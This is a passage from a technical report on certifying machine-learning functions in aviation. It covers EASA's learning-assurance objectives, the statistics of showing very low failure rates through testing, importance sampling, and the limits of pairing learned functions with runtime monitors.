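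In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) groups the evidence into themes such as AI assurance, explainability and human oversight. It advises authorities to consider these together "rather than as separate checklists". It argues that a model's behaviour comes from its data and training, so nobody can judge it without examining both. The amount of evidence should grow with the safety risk and with how far people rely on the output without checking it.

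### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

"Learning assurance" is EASA's term for its version of development assurance for trained models. In conventional development, which follows a V, engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests to the requirements. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes how an earlier joint project extended the V into a W. In the W, developers first work down from the requirements to the data and the training, then back up through tests of the trained model. They then convert the model into a form that can run on the aircraft's computer and test that version too.

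The second round of tests is necessary because conversion can change the model. To fit it onto a small computer, engineers may store its parameters with fewer digits, which can shift its estimates slightly. Tests of the original alone would provide no direct evidence about the version installed on the aircraft.

The operational design domain connects these steps. Under Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024), the applicant (the company seeking approval) lists the domain's parameters and their ranges. For a taxiing function, these might be time of day, cloud, rain, and camera properties such as contrast and blur from vibration. A range can depend on another parameter, so the domain might include heavy rain at noon but not at dusk. The applicant then has to collect data that cover the domain, test the model throughout it, and specify how the system will detect that the aircraft has left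 it.

One way to check coverage is to divide the domain into cells and count the images in each. Twelve daylight hours, five types of cloud and four levels of rain make 240 cells, so 24,000 images would average 100 per cell. Dividing the runway into ten stretches, so that a crossing gets its own cells, makes 2,400 cells and lowers the average to ten images. Two more parameters with ten ranges each would make 240,000 cells, or ten cells for every image.

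EASA acknowledges that a list of parameters may not describe images in enough detail, because nobody can list every possible background. It therefore expects specialists to check whether the list is correct and complete, including conditions that are hard to express as numbers.

The test images also have to be independent of the training images. For safety-related functions, EASA wants no image to appear in both sets, and developers who retrain a model after seeing its test results may need a new test set. For low-criticality functions, EASA would consider allowing some overlap, which can raise the score. For example, a network that is right on 80% of new images and on every training image would score 82% if 10% of the test images were also in the training set.

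### What EASA asks about generalisation, stability and robustness

A model generalises well if it performs about as well on new data as it did in development. EASA asks the applicant for a bound on the difference, in this form:

gap = |error in service − error on the training data|

Pr(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, a network that is wrong on 3% of its training images would be wrong on less than 5% of images in service. This bound would fail for fewer than one in 20 training sets drawn in the same way.

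The concept paper quotes a classical bound from statistical learning theory:

gap < √{[d log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)] / N}

Here N is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models of this type could sort into two classes in every possible way. More flexible types of model have a larger d and need more data. The taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* has about two million parameters. If d were also two million, a gap below 0.01 would require about 250 billion training images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks.

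An applicant can instead derive a bound from a separate test set, in which case the model's complexity doesn't matter. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 independent test images are enough to put the test error within 0.01 of the error in service with 95% confidence. Collecting that many images is practical, but successive images from one landing approach are far from independent. Neither bound covers distribution shift, because both assume that the images in service come from the same distribution as the data.

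EASA calls a trained model stable if ordinary fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, do not greatly change its output. It calls a training method stable if small changes to the data, some wrong labels or a different random starting point still produce much the same model. Neither sense has much to do with stability margins in control engineering. Robustness, in EASA's terms, concerns adverse conditions.

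| Property | Evidence the applicant must supply | Quantity that EASA names | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | A bound on the gap, checked on test data | ε and δ | Applicant |
| Bias and variance | Estimates for the chosen model | Mean and variance of the error on training data | Applicant |
| Stability of the training method | Analysis of changed data, wrong labels and random starting points | None | Applicant |
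| Stability of the model | Tests with ordinary fluctuations across the whole domain | None | Applicant |
| Robustness of the model | Tests with snow or fog, with inputs outside the domain and with deliberately misleading inputs | None | Applicant |

EASA considers formal proofs a promising way to meet the robustness objective, though for now they are limited to local claims. It also suggests using solvers to search for misleading inputs and adding those inputs to the training data.

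The last column of the table is the most controversial part of the scheme. The argument for letting applicants set the limits is that they depend on the use. A position error of one metre may not matter on a wide runway, but it could take up most of the room on a narrow taxiway. The scheme also constrains the applicant's choice. The disturbances in the stability tests must represent the declared domain, and the final test results go back into the aircraft's safety assessment, where a lax limit should conflict with the safety target. That check works only if someone can determine how an error in the network affects the aircraft, which was the hard step in estimating the probability of a runway excursion.

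Under one absolute rule in Issue 02, EASA will not accept a model that keeps learning in service. NASA's adaptive flight controllers adjust their weights after damage, so they would be ineligible no matter how large their delay margin is.

### Trying the methods on aviation tasks

Few applicants would know how to satisfy these objectives without help, so EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). According to EASA (2024), the European Union funded it, and the contractors were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. They studied how to tell whether data represent the domain, how to guarantee performance on new data, and how to assess the robustness of a model and its training method.

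Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024), describe the three tasks on which the team tried its methods:

- Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of 10% of words wrong, whatever the accent, background noise or speed of speech.
- Finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- Reproducing the collision-avoidance tables of ACAS Xu with a neural network.

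None of the tasks involved landing or taxiing by camera, and only one, ACAS Xu, directs an aircraft's flight, so there is some uncertainty in applying the results to a function like TaxiNet.

The team identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. It tried academic methods and commercial tools on numerical tables, images and speech. The speech experiments produced nothing useful. The other methods gave helpful hints, but no tool could isolate the effect of even some of the factors, and an expert had to interpret every result. An applicant can therefore gather evidence about a data set's coverage but cannot yet measure it as a single number.

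The work on generalisation confirmed that theoretical bounds depend heavily on network size. The bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep networks. The team's review also found that some published measures based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a network that looks better by such a measure may do worse on new data. Two attempts to correct the unbalanced training data for ACAS Xu did not clearly improve generalisation.

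Galibert and colleagues also question what an accuracy of 95% means if nobody has examined how the 5% of errors are distributed. In their inspection task, for example, if lightning caused 4% of the damage in the test pictures, a detector could miss all of it and still reach 95% accuracy.

The team compared statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing robustness. Statistical methods measure performance on large test sets. They suit stability, bias and variance, but no sample can cover every possible input. Formal methods give stronger guarantees and can follow a system's behaviour over time, though usually only for small regions of the input. Empirical methods include field trials and expert grading of outputs. They are practical because they use the working system, but Galibert and colleagues would rely on them only for functions of low criticality. The team's summary table of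 these strengths is a judgement made in advance, not a tally of experimental results.

They recommend combining the methods, which is the best practical support for the regulators' position. A formal proof might cover noise around a few hundred images, while statistical tests cover thousands of images from the rest of the domain. However, different methods can miss the same conditions. If the tests and proofs all start from images of one clear afternoon, adding more of either will not show how the function performs at dawn.

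### Rules in preparation

EASA can set requirements for AI before its rules are final. In its May 2023 AI roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules do not cover.

In November 2025 EASA proposed general rules in NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and gave the public three months to comment. EASA presents the specifications as its response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace reports that they apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a further proposal is due in 2026 to fit them into the regulations for each branch of aviation. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI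 in the Cockpit*, the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains by September 2026.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the mandate for this rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 02, so the final rules will probably also require robustness tests but let the applicant propose the limits. The agency similarly advises other authorities to ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and how the developer verified robustness, but gives no numerical limit.

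In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. A model trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labelled images, so coverage depends on the situations in which it practised. The new issue also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. The safety of such a taxiing function could not depend on a pilot noticing that it was drifting.

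*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes a proposal that could reduce the evidence an applicant needs. EASA could lower a function's required assurance level by one step if the function demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. In the past, certification has considered only the harm a system might do when it fails. There is a good argument for counting the benefits too, since refusing a useful warning system means losing the safety it would add. But a function's average benefit doesn't show how it behaves in the conditions where it fails, so a lower assurance level could mean less scrutiny of those conditions.

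Industry is writing a standard to accompany the rules, covering how to develop and assure aircraft and ground equipment that uses machine learning. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, is preparing it as one text with two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Worked examples and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

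In the United States, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* relies on development assurance, which does not fit a trained network well. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021 to 2024 research project, finds that AI has great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but that it is unclear how to certify these uses with confidence. The joint standard is particularly relevant to American applicants because it could supply the method that the FAA's general guidance does not specify. The committee prepared its August 2025 slides for an FAA meeting on AI.

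### Complete evidence for a fragile function

The strongest criticism of this approach is that an applicant could meet every objective and pass a document review with a function that still fails. TaxiNet's developers, for example, could have collected images for every combination of time of day, cloud cover and rain, derived a valid generalisation bound and passed their tests in noise and fog, yet the aircraft would still have veered off at the runway crossing.

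The freedom to choose methods and limits makes this easier. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods applicants should use to meet the objectives. It also reports little guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into requirements for learning assurance. A developer whose network tolerates only mild noise could therefore argue that the operating domain contains only mild noise. An experienced reviewer might object but would have no published figure to cite.

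Defenders of learning assurance can reply that it involves more than paperwork. The robustness objective requires testing the network with inputs outside the declared domain and inputs chosen to cause it to make errors, and either could include a crossing. Specialists must also review the list of parameters, and a professional pilot would probably mention crossings.

TaxiNet's history partly supports this reply. A count of training images by hour would have shown the gaps that probably caused its early-morning failures before anyone ran the aircraft. But retraining on more varied images did not fix the failure at the crossing. The developers needed test results broken down by position along the runway to find that fault, and learning assurance would have caught it only if someone had thought to ask for that breakdown.

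The evidence that learning assurance works is also incomplete. MLEAP concluded that developers can apply the stability and robustness requirements in practice. It did not compare the failure rates of functions developed with and without those requirements, so it does not show whether they make a function safer.

Records from service can fill some of the gaps. EASA wants systems to detect inputs outside their domain, record data and check for gradual changes in performance. Issue 03 also allows "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before anyone relies on it. In a few weeks of ordinary taxiing, the aircraft would pass over many crossings, and the developers could add crossings to the domain and retrain. This works for faults that occur often enough to appear in a trial, but a landing network that fails only in one rare combination of glare and wet runway could complete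 the same trial without error.

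## How much testing a failure rate requires

A trial without errors is still evidence, and its worth is easy to calculate. Suppose a function fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently from one hour to the next. Its chance of completing T hours without a failure is

e^(−λT)

The usual upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean trial would have had only a 5% chance. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so with 95% confidence λ is below about

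3 / T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the FAA's limits, for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | About 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single failure during the trial would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The figures also hold only if nobody changes the function during the trial. Retraining produces a new function, so the count restarts from zero unless the developers can show that the old hours still apply.

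### Why counting camera images does not help

Counting camera images instead of flight hours does not shorten the test. The limit is per hour, and a camera running at 30 images a second takes 108,000 images an hour, so the permitted failure rate per image is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. The rule of three then requires 3.2 × 10¹⁴ images, which take 3 billion hours to collect. The camera would deliver 3 billion images in about 28,000 hours, which the fleet would fly in three and a half days, but that many images would be enough only if the limit were 10⁻⁹ per image.

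Successive images are not independent trials, either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Suppose a network misreads one image in 10,000 on average. If its errors were independent, it would have a 37% chance of reading 10,000 images in a row correctly. Now suppose each misreading has a 99% chance of being followed by another, because the shadow that caused it is still in view. The errors then come in bursts of about 100, and the chance of reading 10,000 in a row correctly rises to 99%. Passing such a test, which lasts five and a half minutes, is therefore almost no evidence that the network misreads fewer than one image in 10,000.

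A whole taxi run or landing is therefore a more sensible trial than an image. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) similarly count each decision by a road vehicle's safety monitor, rather than each sensor reading, as a trial. They accept that even successive decisions are only roughly independent.

### The case that nobody can measure such a rate

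Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument about conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

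The two NASA researchers then asked whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the testing. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% at the first recorded stage of debugging to 0.08% after programmers fixed five more bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each bug is harder to find than the one before because it causes fewer failures.

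Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as evidence arrives. For an observer with no initial opinion, the chance that software survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. It would need a billion failure-free hours of testing to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

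An observer who already had good reason to trust the software could claim more, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such reasons exist. If a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2) by their formula. Ten successes out of ten give only 92%.

They do not consider the target itself unreasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a service life of 30 years, a rate of one failure in a billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

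Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, so the repaired software needs its own long run without failures. Learned functions probably make this problem worse, because retraining can change all of a network's parameters at once, while a programmer who fixes a bug may change only a few lines.

### Mean time between failures for AI

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) argues for applying traditional reliability measures to AI, including the failure rate and the mean time between failures (operating time divided by the number of failures). It compares model drift, the loss of performance as incoming data change, to ageing, and new releases to repairs that should leave the system better than new.

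This works when failures are common enough to count, as in the proposal's case study, which uses status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. An airline could do the same with a taxiing function. If the function hands over to its backup 20 times in 10,000 hours, the mean time between handovers is 500 hours, and a fall to 300 hours would be a useful warning. At one failure in a billion hours, however, there would be no failures to count, so the proposal doesn't solve the problem Butler and Finelli raised.

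The comparison with ageing also needs care, because a fixed network gets worse only when its surroundings change, for example when an airport repaints its markings.

Ashmore (2014) takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. That seems right, and much of the apparent disagreement disappears once both sides state which failure rates they mean. The remaining question is whether simulation or prior evidence can extend measurement to much lower rates.

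### Importance sampling

Most simulated flights are uneventful and reveal little about failures. In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. If condition x has probability p(x) in service and q(x) in the simulations, the estimate from N runs is

estimate = (1 / N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × fᵢ, with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not.

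Suppose a blinding sun occurs in one landing in 10,000, and a landing function fails in 10% of those landings and never otherwise. The true failure probability is one in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would almost certainly show no failure. If engineers put the blinding sun into half of the 1,000 runs, they would see about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is one in 100,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 5 million runs for the same precision.

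The estimate is right on average only if q gives every condition that can cause a failure a nonzero probability. Any error in p also carries over to the estimate. If the blinding sun really occurs in one landing in 1,000, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate, and more simulations would not reveal this.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that detects runways. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. After each round, they used a statistical model to predict where the network would miss the runway and to select new points in unexplored areas, along the edges of the failure regions and among the most likely failures. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs. After weighting, the estimated failure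 probability was 0.58%, so ordinary sampling would have found only about six failures in the same number of runs.

This greatly reduces the testing needed, and the team was using the method to supplement FAA certification work on an autonomous cargo aircraft. But 0.58% is a failure probability per image, and the team warns that it depends heavily on the angles and distances they assumed. They also calculated it from the statistical model's predictions, not directly from the 999 runs. The runs varied only two quantities, which did not include weather or time of day, the causes of many of TaxiNet's failures.

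Failure rates are harder to estimate in longer simulations because the disturbance can change at every step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a network to choose each disturbance according to the current state of the aircraft. With 50,000 simulations per estimate, the average error was 18% for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, compared with 54% for ordinary sampling, and 9% for a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, compared with 74%.

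Their tests also show that an estimate can look precise but be wrong. A simulated pendulum could fall to the left or right, but an older method learned to sample only one side. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error.

Delecki and colleagues used 10 million ordinary simulations to estimate the true failure probabilities in the two aircraft tests, which were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. Checking the method as precisely at a failure probability of one in a billion would take more than 200 billion simulations. Its accuracy at the rates that matter most in aviation therefore has to be extrapolated from tests at much higher rates.

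### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers can also search for the most likely way a system could fail without estimating a failure rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adaptive Stress Testing* for prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, while the FAA was developing it. A learning algorithm controls the random events in a simulation of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and searches for the most likely series of events that leads to a near mid-air collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

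Among the runs that end this way, the algorithm looks for those with the highest sum of the logarithms of the event probabilities. If three events that each have a probability of 0.1 lead to a collision, the sum is −6.9. If a single event with a probability of one in 100,000 leads to one, the sum is −11.5. The search would report the first case, which is 100 times as likely and so more urgent to fix. Without this criterion, a search would turn up many collisions that no system could avoid, such as another aircraft swerving into the path at the last moment.

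Lee and colleagues ran the search on encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported the results to the ACAS X developers. Another version of the algorithm simulates ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and looks for encounters in which only ACAS X fails. Engineers could use the same comparison to check whether a retrained network fails anywhere the old version succeeded.

The search cannot prove that no failures exist, and the probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total failure probability. If that failure has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and 1,000 others have a probability of 10⁻⁹ each, the total is about 100 times as high.

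### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's argument allows strong claims that rest on strong prior evidence, but nobody can justify a complete set of beliefs about every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability per run is at most ε. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the statement.

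Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure probability is no higher than b, which is larger than ε. In the worst case, a good function fails with probability exactly ε and a bad one with probability just above b, because these are the hardest to tell apart. After n clean runs, the confidence in b is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence in ε. Take each hour as a run, with b at one in a billion and ε at one in 10 billion. With θ at 90%, the assessor needs about 830 million clean hours to reach 95% confidence. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would take 277 years. With θ at 50%, the requirement is 3.3 billion hours, more than under the rule of three.

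So the method helps only an assessor who was already nearly convinced. Evidence from learning assurance and formal proofs is the natural basis for θ, but there seems to be no record of how often learned functions with such evidence turn out to be this reliable.

Recent work shows how much damage one failure can do. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad distinguish a monitor's false alarms from its missed detections and compare an assessor who knows which type occurred with one who knows only that a failure occurred. Applying their formulas to the numbers above, and assuming that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, gives these requirements for 95% confidence:

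| Evidence | Total runs needed |
|---|---|
| No failures | 0.83 billion |
| One failure, type not recorded | 13.9 billion |
| One failure, type recorded | 16.2 billion |

If the assessor sets a minimum only for the two types of error combined, and the log records the type of each error, no number of clean runs is enough. The least favourable belief is then that a good monitor never makes the type of error recorded, so a single such error rules out the monitor being good.

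A less detailed log thus supports a stronger claim, when it should not, and Salako and Muhammad warn that an assessor may use such a log cautiously and still be too optimistic. However, the size of the penalty depends on the minimum, which nobody can measure. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would cut the last requirement in the table from 16.2 billion to 8.5 billion. Their earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, which an operator may find easier to use than a bound on the failure rate.

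In an example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 100,000 and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If the assessor allows some chance that the tests are correlated rather than independent, tests without failures at first raise confidence and eventually lower it.

A system that fails once in 100,000 independent tests has about a 0.005% chance of passing a million in a row. But if the tests are so alike that the first result decides all the others, a system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of them. The longer a system goes without failing, the more plausible it becomes that the tests are alike. In practice, the tests may be too easy, as with a million images of one clear runway, or the testers may be missing failures. Salako and Zhao find that an assessor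 can sometimes be more confident in a system after seeing a few failures than after seeing none.

### Splitting the target between a function and its monitor

Engineers can try to avoid the problem by pairing a learned function with a runtime monitor that rejects its bad outputs. Suppose the function fails in one hour out of 10,000 and the monitor is unable to detect bad outputs in one hour out of 100,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide in one hour out of a billion. By the rule of three, supporting the two individual rates takes only 30,000 failure-free test hours for the function and 300,000 for the monitor.

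The joint failure rate is much higher if the function and monitor can fail from the same cause. If 1% of the function's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both use a camera that has fogged over, the joint rate is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. That is 1,000 times the target, although each part still meets its own target.

Butler and Finelli explain why testing cannot easily exclude this. If the function fails once per 10,000 hours, the monitor can miss at most one in 100,000 of those failures to keep the joint rate at one per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence requires observing 300,000 function failures and having the monitor catch every one. That many failures would take 3 billion hours to occur, as long as it would take to test the whole system directly.

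A test with no failures can also be misleading. In one of their examples, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the real joint rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

Experiments with conventional software give good reason to expect shared failures. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute such results partly to some inputs being harder than others for any program. Suppose that 1% of images are hard, and that a function and its monitor each fail on 1% of the hard images and on no others. Each fails on one image in 10,000, so independence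 across all images would give a joint failure rate of one in 100 million. Even if their failures are independent among the hard images, the actual joint rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

A monitor that uses a different source of information is therefore more useful than a second network that processes the same image. Fog does not affect a GPS monitor like the one Collins Aerospace built for taxiing. A power failure could still disable both the monitor and the image-based network. An error in the surveyed position of the centreline could also make both wrong, if the developers used the same survey to label the training images.

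### Evidence that would settle the question

For a function whose failure would have only major effects, hours in service can show that it meets the required failure rate. The operator would need 300,000 failure-free hours with one fixed version of the function, across a mix of airports, weather and daylight that matches its future use.

Functions that act only occasionally are also easier to test, even when their failure would be catastrophic. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month instead of ten a second, and each input still takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Suppose that an aircraft needs a collision warning once in 1,000 hours. The warning system could then be allowed to fail in one encounter in a million, and 3 million independent simulated encounters without a failure would be enough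 to show that it meets this limit, provided that they represent real ones. The reduction is much smaller for landing guidance, which would still need 1.5 billion successful landings if the aircraft landed every two hours.

For such a function, the most convincing evidence would come from a design that doesn't require the network to be so reliable. The team would measure how often each operating condition occurs, use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate, and run a directed search for failures that the sampling missed. It would then provoke hundreds of thousands of varied failures of the function and check that a monitor with a separate source of information catches them. Provoked failures can replace 3 billion hours of waiting only if they resemble those that would occur in service, so the team would also have to compare them with failures recorded in flight.

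Disproving a claimed failure rate takes much less testing than supporting it. If the true rate is one failure per billion hours, the chance of any failure in the first 100,000 hours is one in 10,000, so a single dangerous failure in that time would be enough to reject the claim.

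## Whether scores from simulations and components predict behaviour in flight

However many simulated landings succeed, they are evidence about an aircraft only if the function behaves the same way in flight. Flight tests are expensive, so most scores for learned functions come from stored images, a flight simulator or a component tested alone. Critics doubt that such scores apply to anything beyond the test. Defenders reply that every test is a simplification, and that engineers can measure how far to trust it.

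### Three tests of a metric

A good resilience metric should give worse scores to more severe known faults, and it should predict later failure. It should also rank systems in the same order when the setting changes, so that the better of two landing networks in a simulator is also the better one at a real airport.

Responding to damage is the easiest of these tests for a score to pass, and most of the published evidence is of this kind. NASA's estimated delay margin rose with the delay its damaged aircraft could tolerate, rotor autocorrelation rose as van Beers and colleagues cut more off a drone's propellers, and recovery cost rose when researchers disturbed a household robot. But a count of the missing propeller pieces would also pass this test, and engineers would learn nothing new from it.

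A score predicts failure only if it comes before the failure and improves on what engineers would have guessed without it. The taxiing model of Asaadi and colleagues detected excursions in conditions that were new to it, but those excursions were also simulated.

A stable ranking is enough for a team that only has to choose between two networks, but a regulator comparing a failure rate with a limit needs that rate to be accurate.

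Robotics researchers have developed measures of how well a simulator ranks systems. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the ordinary correlation between simulated and real success rates is unstable when the systems perform about equally well. An alternative is the mean maximum rank violation, which is based on the pairs of systems that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. For each system, it takes the largest real performance gap in any such pair, or zero if the system is in none, then averages these values across all systems. Suppose three landing networks succeed in 80%, 78% and 50% of real landings. If the simulator swaps the first two, the violation is (2 + 2 + 0) / 3, or 1.3 percentage points, which hardly matters. If it swaps the last two, the violation is (0 + 28 + 28) / 3, or 18.7 percentage points.

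### From a component's score to the aircraft's path

A component with a better score can make the aircraft perform worse. For example, two networks might estimate the position of the taxiing Caravan. Network A always places the aircraft half a metre too far to the right. Network B has no bias, but its errors vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 1 metre. On stored images, A scores better, with a mean absolute error of 0.5 metres against 0.8 for B.

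For small angles, the steering rule and the aircraft's motion (at 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and rear wheels) combine into

p″ + 0.44p′ + 0.065p = −0.065e

Here p is the true distance from the centreline, p′ and p″ are its rate of change and acceleration, and e is the network's error. Network A's constant error leaves the aircraft half a metre to the left of the line. With network B, the errors push the aircraft one way and then the other, and the result is

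standard deviation of p = σ × √(0.065Δ / 0.88)

where σ is the standard deviation of the network's errors and Δ is the time between images. At ten images a second, this gives about 0.09 metres. Network A therefore leaves the aircraft nearly six times as far from the line as network B typically does.

The advantage shrinks if B's errors persist. If each error lasted a full second, perhaps because the same skid mark stayed in view, the standard deviation would be 0.27 metres. An error that lasted for the whole run would act like A's bias. A score from shuffled images cannot distinguish these cases, so a component test should also report the average error in each condition and how long errors last.

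*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a component's uncertainty estimates help the whole system. It studies two systems, one for driving a car and one that warns pilots about to land of vehicles on the runway. In the runway system, tested with Boeing data, a neural network detects possible vehicles and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker then links the detections over time and determines whether a vehicle is present.

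Like the resilience capacity proposed for factories, their robustness metric is the size of the set of disturbances that the system tolerates:

S = {ε : the average cost with disturbance ε is below c}

For the runway system, ε is the amount added to the brightness of every pixel, and the cost is an error rate. Robustness is the share of the tested brightness range that falls in S. The team compared a baseline tracker that ignores the confidence scores with three that use them. The "naive" tracker uses each score as it arrives, while the other two use the mean and variance of recent scores.

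| Tracker | Miss rate | Robustness (misses) | False-positive rate | Robustness (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.217 | 93% | 0.048 | 80% |
| Naive | 0.286 | 22% | 0.032 | 0% |
| Regression | 0.227 | 77% | 0.075 | 56% |
| Histogram | 0.204 | 82% | 0.079 | 17% |

The baseline was the most robust on both error rates, although it did not use uncertainty. The team suggests that a tracker can do little to recover when a brightness change makes the detector miss a vehicle. On a third measure, the accuracy of the tracked positions, the order was reversed and the baseline scored 0%.

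The same happened with road vehicles. Two designs that kept to their lane when uncertain tolerated every tested disturbance if scored on a broad measure of driving quality, but none if scored on distance from other vehicles. The ranking of designs therefore depends on the chosen measure, much as the ranking of performance curves depends on Q.

Some of the zeros are probably due to too little data rather than fragility. The naive tracker's false-positive rate in unaltered images was 0.032, below the limit of 0.11, so the set of tolerated disturbances should at least include no disturbance. But the method counts a disturbance as tolerated only if the data support that with enough confidence, and the tests covered only 11 brightness levels.

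The study's more useful finding is that badly calibrated confidence scores from the detector hurt the naive tracker most. The study grouped tracks by how badly their scores were calibrated, then counted how often each tracker did poorly in each group. For illustration, suppose 20% of tracks have badly calibrated scores, and two trackers each fail on 5% of the other tracks. A tracker that fails on 50% of the badly calibrated tracks fails on 14% overall, while one that fails on 15% of them fails on 7% overall. The same detector, with the same calibration error, can therefore lead to twice as many failures in one system as in another.

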